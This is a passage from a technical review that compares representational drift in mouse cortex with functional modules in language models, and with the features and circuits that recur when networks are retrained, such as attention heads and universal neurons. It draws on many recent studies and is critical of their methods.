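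Readjustment would be easier if the relationships between activity patterns stayed the same. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice walking through a figure-8 maze over 47 days. The correlation between the population's activity in different sessions fell from 0.47 for neighboring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones. The drift looked like a rotation, which changes what each neuron does but preserves the distances between the patterns for different places in the maze. A readout would still fail after a large rotation unless it rotated in the same way. Researchers have proposed a similar rotation between artificial networks from separate training runs.

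Schoonover and colleagues found that the relationships between responses to dissimilar odors also changed, so rotation does not describe every case. They questioned whether piriform cortex is the area that finally identifies an odor. If it is not, changes in its responses would not make stable behavior hard to explain. This objection is weaker for parietal cortex, because silencing it disrupted the task.

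### Separating drift from changes in behavior

Some apparent drift comes from changes in the animal's state. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, analyzed recordings from mice that saw the same film clip in two blocks more than an hour apart. Neural responses differed most between blocks in the mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, had changed most. Responses were fairly stable in animals whose behavior stayed steady. These recordings lasted only hours, so they cannot show how much of the change over weeks has the same cause.

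Similar problems arise in people. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports drift in human vision, but *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* found that people also change where they look in the same pictures over weeks, which alters the input to visual cortex.

Behavior probably does not explain all of the drift. Peters and colleagues recorded the position, speed, acceleration and force of their mice, and the drift slowed only slightly when they statistically removed the effects of these variables. One remaining weakness is that the reward moved to the other side of the maze after the tenth of 14 sessions, so the longest comparisons include a change in the task.

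*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) examined the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, under more tightly controlled conditions, using virtual reality to control what mice sensed. It found that differences in the surroundings or in behavior had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Of 391 cells that responded to a particular place on the first day, 164 responded to the same place on the fifth, according to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*.

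The more excitable cells in that study drifted less, which suggests that changes in excitability may be one cause of drift. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025) proposes that storing new memories also causes drift by partly overwriting old ones. An earlier finding by Driscoll and colleagues is compatible with this. When they taught mice new wall patterns, neurons that had recently responded to the familiar patterns were especially likely to respond to the new ones.

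### Where neurons drift less

The strength of drift varies between brain areas. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that neurons in the olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of smell processing, responded to odors fairly consistently over months. The evidence for the bulb conflicts, however. *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed recordings from mice repeatedly exposed to odors for 7 to 9 days and found drift, though the relationships between the odor responses remained stable.

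Evidence is mixed for the common suggestion that neurons near the senses must be reliable, while association areas need flexibility for learning. *Feature selectivity is stable in primary visual cortex* supports the first part, but it also cites earlier work in which only 20% to 50% of neurons in that area kept a stable preference for the angle of an edge before training. The suggestion also fits poorly with data from Peters and colleagues, in which visual, touch and motor cortex drifted about as fast as retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation.

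Whether a neuron appears stable can depend on the stimulus. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* found that the same neuron can have stable tuning to simple patterns while its responses to natural films drift, so testing only simple patterns would miss the drift.

A reliable map of areas therefore does not imply that individual neurons keep the same roles. In the parietal experiment, the share of neurons with a preferred location in the maze stayed about the same, but which neurons had one changed over time, so a scan that averaged over them might have shown no change. The direct evidence about single neurons comes mostly from mice. Human neurons could drift at a different rate, and maps of human cortical areas cannot show whether they do. Drift also does not show that the map of areas is unreliable. Mice still needed parietal cortex for the maze task weeks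 after they had mastered it, by which time many of its neurons would have changed roles.

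## Functional modules in ordinarily trained networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and switch any of them off, so they can study more closely how a group of neurons can keep its role while its members change. But the comparison with cortex only makes sense if ordinary training produces specialized groups of units without special pressure toward modularity.

Researchers use the word "module" in two senses. A structural module is a group of units with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. A functional module is a group of units that serves one family of tasks. A network can have one kind of module without the other.

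### Structural modularity and Newman's Q

The usual measure of structural modularity is Q, named after the physicist Mark Newman. Take a network with m edges (connections) and divide its nodes into groups. Then

Q = Σ [ L_c/m − (d_c/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L_c is the number of edges inside group c, and d_c is the group's degree, the number of edge ends attached to its nodes. L_c/m is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The squared term is the share expected if the edges were rewired at random without changing any node's number of connections.

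For example, two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with seven edges. Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 7, because two of its corners have two connections and the third has three. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Worse divisions lower Q, to 0.12 if one of the two joining corners moves to the other triangle's group and to 0 if all six nodes form one group. With two groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.36 is fairly high.

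### Structure without function

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network to test whether structural modules become functional ones. The network had two modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. This task strongly favors a division of labor, because each module can recognize its own digit and pass the other module only whether that digit is odd or even.

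The researchers connected all the neurons within each module and varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules. Internal connections then make up 1/(1 + p) of the total, compared with the half expected by chance, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

When one in six of the possible cross-connections exists, Q is 0.36, the same as for the two triangles. An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, reported that a network with a Q of 0.35 can have little or no functional specialization. It scored each module by comparing how strongly the module's activity or weights related to the two digits:

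specialization = (own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit)

For example, if a researcher could read a module's own digit from its activity 90% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, the score would be 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. On two of the three measures in the 2021 version, specialization began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where about 99% of possible cross-connections were missing. The 2025 version used somewhat different measures and smaller modules, and again found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4.

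Limited resources did more than modular wiring to produce specialization. When both modules received both digits, they specialized only if each was too small to recognize two digits by itself. They did not specialize when the digits were correlated, because each digit then helped predict the other. Specialization could also change within a fraction of a trial. If the modules had many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both modules specialized in that digit.

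These networks are tiny, and the measures covered only the two modules the researchers had built in, so they would have missed a specialized group spread across both. They also missed a division of labor that often appeared, in which one module made all the final decisions and the other supplied information. The experiment is a convincing counterexample, but it doesn't show how often structure and function fail to match in larger networks.

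Structural modularity is of limited use for transformers because all the components communicate through the residual stream, so the wiring has no obvious modules. Researchers therefore look for functional modules directly, usually with two tests. In the first, they find the units that matter most for each task and measure how much these sets overlap. In the second, they ablate the units important for one task and see which other tasks the network then performs worse on. The tests are best used together, because overlapping sets might contain units with little effect on the answer, and an ablation that impairs performance on one task might impair it on all the others too.

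### Four domains in six language models

In an early example, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to recognize both faces and objects. The networks developed one subnetwork for faces and another for objects without any built-in division. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* and ask whether language models develop a similar division between much broader abilities.

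The 46 tasks covered four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. Language tasks tested grammar, word forms and word categories. Formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and computer code, which engage the brain's multiple-demand network. Physical reasoning tasks included questions such as whether an object floats or sinks, and social reasoning tasks included inferring what someone feels or believes. The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters and came from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama). They date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may be organized differently.

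Every task consisted of paired problems with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, or "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". For each neuron in the MLP layers, the researchers then computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and its gradient is 0.5. Its attribution for choosing between "are" and "is" is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Another neuron with the same activations but a gradient of 0 has an attribution of 0, because it responds to the plural without affecting the verb. This method, attribution patching, is a fast approximation of activation patching that scores all neurons at once.

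For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 1,000 neurons per task, this would mean about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Two random sets of that size, drawn from a million neurons, would share about one. The domains are therefore only relatively separate, since even tasks in different domains share many more high-scoring neurons than expected by chance.

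The researchers also sorted the tasks into four clusters using only these overlaps. The clusters matched the four domains well, with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

The ablation test targeted the top neurons for one task and measured the model's accuracy on another. It replaced the neurons' activations with those they would have had on the alternative version of the problem, rather than silencing them. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

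| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning, so the evidence for a social module is weaker than for the other three.

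Unlike cortical areas, these groups do not occupy separate places. Neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the middle and later layers, and only language neurons are also common in the early ones. The correspondence with the brain is partly assumed. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks by what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but they acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested in people.

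#### What the agreement between models means

The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs of models. This correlation measures only whether the same tasks tend to share neurons in each model. It would be just as high if two models each used one set of neurons for both addition and code, but the individual neurons in those sets did completely different things. Matching individual neurons across models requires other methods.

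Han and colleagues also studied only existing models, without retraining them. The models differ in design and training data, so the result is broader in that respect than a comparison of training runs. But it does not show how much the groups would vary if a developer trained the same model again from new random weights.

### Whether the tasks create the pattern

The overlaps might reflect similar wording and formatting rather than shared reasoning, since tasks in the same domain use similar words and seven of the nine physical tasks share a single prompt format. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by text similarity. None of four similarity measures recovered the domains nearly as well as the neurons did. The best scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after a statistical correction for text similarity. But when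 the correction used a measure designed to match human judgments of meaning, the remaining effect was only about a third as large as with the other three, so similar meaning probably explains some of the overlap.

Han and colleagues also ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It got both versions right for 77% of language problems but only 3% to 9% of problems in the reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. On the reasoning problems, it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with about 4.3 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

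This is reasonable evidence, but GPT-2 is an imperfect control. Attribution patching is used to identify neurons that make a model switch its answer, so it can detect little in a model that rarely switches. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Untrained copies of the same six models would have shown more directly how much of the overlap comes from learning.

### Overlap before learning

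Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, ran this kind of control on a smaller model. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 98,304 MLP neurons, from random weights and applied attribution patching at every step. Their clearest results concern one grammatical construction, agreement between a noun and the word before it. One task used regular nouns ("that boy", "those boys"), another used irregular nouns ("that axis", "those axes"), and a third inserted an adjective ("this bad dish").

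Li and Li selected the top 1% of neurons (983) for each task and measured the fraction that two tasks shared. This measure gives higher numbers than the Jaccard index, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues. Before any training, the regular and irregular tasks shared 15.3% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline of 4.2%. That baseline was the average overlap of these two tasks with the adjective version after the first step.

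An untrained network has no grammatical function, so this overlap cannot be a functional module. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks use nearly identical sentences, so similar inputs pass through the same random weights and the same neurons rank highest. The amount of overlap hardly changed with different random starting weights, which fits this explanation. Some of the agreement between the six large models could also come from the prompts. The choice of answer words seems to matter too, since changing them replaced about 85% of a task's top neurons in Li and Li's tests with artificial sentences.

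Training then added much more overlap, mostly in two jumps. In one run, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks rose by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15.4 points at step 80, which brought it above 50%. In the other run, the jumps came at steps 23 to 25 and at about step 75. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was increasing throughout. Li and Li found that the learning rate did not match the size of the jumps well, but they did not repeat the training with a different learning rate to rule it out as a cause.

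As in the mouse recordings, the size of the overlap was much more stable than its membership, although this network was still learning. Li and Li's counts for one run imply that the two tasks shared 405 top neurons at step 24. Only 165 of these were also in the shared group at step 80, and 353 others had joined. In the first 85 steps, 2,303 neurons belonged to the group at some point, and 1,124 of them moved in or out at least three times. Some of this movement may be an artifact, because the measurements alternated between two settings on odd and even steps. The comparison between steps 24 and 80 avoids that problem, since both are even.

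The language tasks rose above the baseline, but the physical and social tasks, which the model barely learned, did not. This supports the idea that modules develop as a network learns, but a model of this size cannot show whether physical or social modules would form in the same way.

Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because they reduce interference. If the same neurons served several kinds of computation, learning one could overwrite another. Li and Li reply that interference cannot have produced a pattern that exists before learning. This is true of the initial overlap but does not rule out interference as a cause of the later jumps. In one of their runs, the two tasks' demands on the shared neurons came into conflict as the group grew and then became compatible again. This sign of interference was much weaker in the other run.

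The two runs also used different numerical precision, so differences between their results are hard to interpret. Both runs cover only the beginning of training, since Li and Li followed the model for at most 165 steps, whereas the published Pythia models trained for 143,000.

### Circuits for grammar and circuits for knowledge

Other work compares whole circuits instead of the most important neurons. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five formal tasks, which concern correct language, and five functional tasks, which require knowledge or reasoning. In people, the language network handles the formal side, and other brain networks handle most of the functional side.

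For each task they found a small set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of all connections on average. Nearly all overlaps between circuits were low. The main exceptions were closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, whose circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. If the models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for different formal tasks should instead have overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

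The researchers then used a circuit found for one task to perform another. They call the result cross-task faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the whole model's performance on the second task, m₀ is its performance when every component receives activations from a misleading input, and m_C is its performance when only the first task's circuit receives correct activations. A value of 1 means that this circuit is enough to recover the whole model's performance, and 0 means that it gives no improvement over m₀.

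| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The formal tasks formed a separate cluster on this second measure, but the separation was slight. A typical formal circuit recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers. Removing the connections common to every task cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

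Han and colleagues object that the functional category groups abilities that depend on different brain networks. This could explain why functional tasks had so little in common, but not the low overlap among formal tasks, which the brain's language network handles together.

### Localizers borrowed from neuroscience

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localizer for the human language network to language models, selecting the units whose activations differed most between sentences and invented words. When they set these units' activations to zero, the models did worse on language tasks.

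Hanna and colleagues doubt that this identifies a language network. Activations are rarely zero in normal use, so setting them to zero can disrupt a model whatever the units normally do. Also, a few units in each layer have activations up to 20 times larger than the others, and a method that looks for large differences tends to pick these outliers. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. The localizer may therefore find units that the model needs for all tasks, rather than units specific to language.

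Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) later found similar problems with other abilities in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then zeroed the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from zeroing the bottom 1% or a random 1%.

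Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units did the most damage. Zeroing units from the mathematics localizer also impaired theory of mind more than zeroing units from the theory-of-mind localizer, on all three benchmarks. This is strong evidence against using these localizers to find modules, because they failed the basic test of specificity across many models.

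Better test material may help researchers find causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. For *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote a much larger set of stories, with 100 new items for each condition, and report such evidence where the small sets had failed to provide it. They also suggest that models use some of the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for working out what a speaker means. If so, a social module would not be limited to reasoning about beliefs.

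The best evidence for localizers so far comes from grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for the units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in each of 67 constructions. When they split the sentences for each construction in half and searched with each half, 63% to 95% of the units matched, depending on the construction. Only 1% matched when they randomly labeled the sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A localizer that picked out large, erratic units should have found the same ones in both halves even with random labels, so this result partly addresses the objection about outliers.

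Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. In some models, units that responded reliably to a construction apparently contributed little to the model's judgments about it.

In the same study, different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between a noun and the word before it, shared 15% to 23% of their units. They shared only 6% to 8% with constructions that did not involve agreement, and some other grammatical categories had hardly any units in common. Five of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used test agreement, so their language module may be partly an agreement module. That would also help explain why Hanna and colleagues, who used a more varied set of formal tasks, found little overlap.

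### Neurons for Chinese and English

The most systematic check across models concerns two languages rather than two kinds of reasoning. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. They looked for a double dissociation, in which switching off a model's Chinese neurons impairs its Chinese more than its English, and switching off its English neurons does the opposite. Neuropsychologists value this pattern because general damage can't easily explain it.

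Switching off Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Switching off English neurons had a clear selective effect in only five, so only five showed the full double dissociation. Wu and colleagues also combined the two effects into one test, which was positive in every model, but a strong effect for Chinese can make this test positive even when the effect for English is absent or reversed. In Llama 3.1 70B, the selectivity score was 8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, so switching off the supposed English neurons hurt Chinese more than English.

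The imbalance between the languages also depended on how the researchers chose the neurons. They first ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by the difference in activity between the languages. With this ranking, selectivity for English became significant in seven models, and two models lost their selectivity for Chinese. A neuron can be very active during English text without having much effect on the model's predictions. Wu and colleagues conclude that most models have some language-specific structure, but that its form depends on how importance is defined.

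This is a reason for caution about the study of four domains, which used only one way of ranking neurons. Han and colleagues did vary the cutoff for counting a neuron as important and the type of ablation.

### How the results change with the method

The cutoff makes a large difference. The overlaps below are averages for the six models, while the ablation results come from Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ablation drop within domains | Ablation drop across domains |
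|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains at every cutoff, but the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4 as the sets grow. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which accounts for part of the decline. Han and colleagues attribute the rest to weaker neurons that serve many domains. This may reconcile their findings with those of Hanna and colleagues, because a few very influential neurons can be quite specialized even if a circuit that performs the whole task also needs many shared components. The two studies differ in other ways, including model size and the units they compared, so this explanation needs testing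 on the same models and tasks.

The type of ablation changes the size of the effects more than their direction. The main experiment gave the selected neurons activations that push the model toward the wrong answer. When the researchers instead replaced activations with their average in Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain drop shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2 for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for the physical domain. Performance still fell less on tasks outside the targeted domain. The headline figure of 25.9 points therefore measures how easily a few neurons can push a model toward wrong answers, and greatly overstates how much ability the model loses without them.

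The relative specialization of the most influential neurons holds up best under these checks. It appears in all six large models, at every cutoff and with three types of ablation, and the shared units for grammatical agreement support it using a different method. The evidence for specialization is good for language and formal reasoning, fair for physical reasoning and weak for social reasoning. It does not support a single language module like the brain's language network, and simple activity localizers do not reliably find modules for mathematics or theory of mind.

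The modules also lack sharp boundaries, which limits their use. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of neurons for one task instead of the top 0.1% more than doubled the impairment on related tasks, but increased it about eightfold on unrelated tasks.

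## What recurs when the same network is trained again

Han and colleagues looked for modules only in finished models. Training the same network again from new random weights shows which parts of it follow from its design and data and which depend on the initial weights. This takes a lot of computation, so most such experiments use small models.

Another experiment takes less compute because it keeps one trained model and retrains only the sparse autoencoder that researchers use to read it. Its results are easy to mistake for results about the model. If the features change, the ambiguity is in the autoencoder's description of the model, since the model is the same.

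### Why "the same neuron" has no fixed meaning

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings. Each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons and therefore far more orderings.

MLP neurons cannot be mixed with one another without changing the network's output, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, such as setting negative values to zero. The residual stream has no such step between one component's output and the next component's input, so rotating it, along with the matrices that act on it, does not change the network's output.

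*Polymorphism Is Rotation* states that this works only if any learned per-coordinate scaling of the stream is first moved into the matrices that follow. Many models rescale the stream before each component uses it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation leaves unchanged. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and this step depends on the coordinates. Moving those factors into the matrices that follow makes the rotation harmless and does not change what the model computes.

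A two-dimensional example shows how a rotation can mislead a researcher. Suppose that in the first run the stream is (2, 1) for a plural noun and (−2, 1) for a singular one. A probe is a detector that computes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe w = (1, 0) returns the first coordinate, which is 2 for plural and −2 for singular. Suppose the second run learns the same thing rotated by a quarter turn, so that every vector (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

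| | Stream in run 1 | Stream in run 2 | Old probe on run 2 | Rotated probe on run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| Singular | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |

The old probe gives −1 for both singular and plural, so a researcher might conclude that the second run does not distinguish them. Rotating the probe to (0, 1) restores the original outputs, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any rotation R and activation h. The second run's later layers also have rotated weights, so both runs make the same predictions.

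A fair comparison therefore has to ignore ordering and rotation, or undo them first, but a comparison that ignores too much will make different networks look alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the same two models can count as similar or different depending on the criterion. For example, stretching all the distances between activations nonlinearly can leave every input's nearest neighbors the same while lowering a score based on the distances.

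### An early test on group operations

In one of the first systematic tests, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of a list. The task, described in *A Toy Model of Universality*, was simple enough for them to work out the whole algorithm. They concluded that the networks used the same general method across runs, representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. But a group has several basic sets of such matrices, and the sets a network used varied from run to run, as did the order in which it learned them.

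Later researchers disputed even the general method. Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings of five and six items and described an algorithm based on subgroups instead. Another team then proposed a fuller description to reconcile the two accounts. It can therefore be hard to tell whether two runs learn the same algorithm, even for a tiny network, because the answer depends on which description is right and how detailed it is.

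### Attention heads across 50 retrainings

Attention heads are easier to compare across training runs than most parts of a transformer. For each token, a head assigns attention weights to that token and the earlier ones, which gives a table indexed by position in the prompt. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change this table, so the only remaining problem is that the heads may be in a different order in each run.

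Bali and colleagues used these tables to compare 26 model configurations with 7 million to 124 million parameters. The smaller ones had two, four or eight layers with 8 or 16 heads each, and the researchers trained each of them 50 times. They trained the largest design, GPT-2 small, five times per configuration. To score a head h in one run, they did the following:

1. Give both runs the same prompts and compute the cosine similarity between h's attention table and that of each head in the same layer of the other run. A cosine of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern.
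2. Average the similarity over the prompts.
3. Keep the best-matching head.
4. Repeat for all the other runs and average the results.

As a formula, with A for the attention tables, j for the candidate heads in run n, and p for the prompts:

S(h) = averageₙ maxⱼ averageₚ cos(A_h(p), A_j(p))

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose toward the last layers. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer, but heads in the middle layers often matched one in a neighboring layer.

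A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads recur, and unrelated heads can score well on short prompts. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another always to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second token's previous token is the first, so the two heads agree on those two rows and no others. On a prompt of n tokens their similarity is 2/n, which is 0.67 for three tokens but only 0.04 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. Some drop would happen anyway, because heads have few tokens to attend to in a short prompt, so their attention patterns cannot differ much.

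The middle layers may look less stable partly because their heads are more distinctive. Heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbors in the same layer, and a head with many near-duplicates is easy to match in another run, especially since several heads can share the same match.

To find out how much the unstable heads matter, the researchers ablated heads one at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within the later layers, less stable heads tended to be more important, which would mean that the heads most worth explaining are also the hardest to find again. But the correlations were small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence.

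The residual stream was much more consistent between runs than the heads were. Bali and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment, which tests whether inputs that produce similar activations in one run also do so in another. The numbers are not directly comparable with those for heads, because this score is computed over a whole layer rather than a single head. The result is still plausible, since a layer's total output could be similar in two runs even if the individual heads contribute to it differently.

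#### The effect of weight decay

Some of the instability depends on how developers train the model. Heads were less stable in layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends. The researchers therefore trained matching sets of models with two optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight adjustments), Adam and AdamW. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, and it hardly affected how well those models predicted text. Stability improved little in shallow models with MLPs.

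*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested how long image networks keep traces of their random starting weights by varying the size of those weights. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, final accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on that size. A higher learning rate combined with weight decay cut the spread to 0.3 points. Adam without weight decay reduced it to 4.3 points, so erasing this trace cannot fully explain why AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam, does better than Adam. The experiment measured accuracy, which can be the same in networks with different parts.

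AdamW is already the usual choice for training language models, so the results with plain Adam probably overstate how unstable heads are in practice.

### The timing of heads and their position

Researchers can also define a behavior in advance and look for it in every run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A head's score was its average attention from each token to the one just before it:

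R_h = 1/(n − 1) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

At every size, a head with strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens in the training data. The curves for the highest-scoring head had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the behavior appeared somewhat earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

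The position of these heads was less predictable. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Their position also varied considerably between model sizes.

The high correlations make the timing look more exact than it is. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, and Trott sampled only 16 points in each run. The curves also follow whichever head scores highest at each point, so they would not show if a different head took over the role. Still, these heads appeared in all the runs at roughly the same stage, which is good evidence that the behavior itself recurs. Trott did not test how much the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

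In a related experiment, Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that clarifies it. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a model has to use the preceding word to tell them apart. In all nine runs of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

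This probably doesn't independently confirm the result about previous-token heads. The clarifying word in these sentences always comes directly before the noun, so a plain previous-token head would also score well. When the researchers put a phrase such as "kind of" between the two words, the highest-scoring head in their main Pythia-14M model attended mostly to the inserted phrase. The two experiments may therefore have tracked some of the same heads. Pythia-14M is also poor at the task. Its internal distances between uses of a word explain only 15% of the variation in people's ratings of how related the meanings are, compared with 52% for Pythia-410M.

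If a head moves by one layer between training runs, an inspector with a test for its behavior can quickly find it again by testing every head, since Pythia-14M has only 24. This doesn't work for a head whose behavior is unfamiliar, because no one has yet written a test for it.

### Neurons with a counterpart in another run

Individual MLP neurons recur much less often than these simple head behaviors. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) introduced the usual test and found that 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another run.

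Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied this test to five runs of GPT-2 small at several points in training. They compared each neuron k with every neuron ℓ in another run and computed

excess(k) = maxₗ corr(k, ℓ) − maxₗ corr(k, ℓ*)

Here corr(k, ℓ) is the correlation between the two neurons' activations over 5 million tokens. The starred units are random mixtures of the neurons in a layer of the other run, so the subtraction removes agreement that does not depend on individual neurons. If a neuron correlates at 0.80 with its best match and at 0.25 with the best random mixture, its excess is 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

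Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons met the cutoff, or about 2,100 of the model's 36,864. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 raised the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4%. These figures are averages over comparisons between two runs, so the share of neurons with a counterpart in all five runs cannot be higher.

Most universal neurons appeared early. A quarter of the way through training, 4.7% of neurons were already universal. Over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Persistence was highest in layers 10 and 11, at more than 90%, and lower in the early middle layers.

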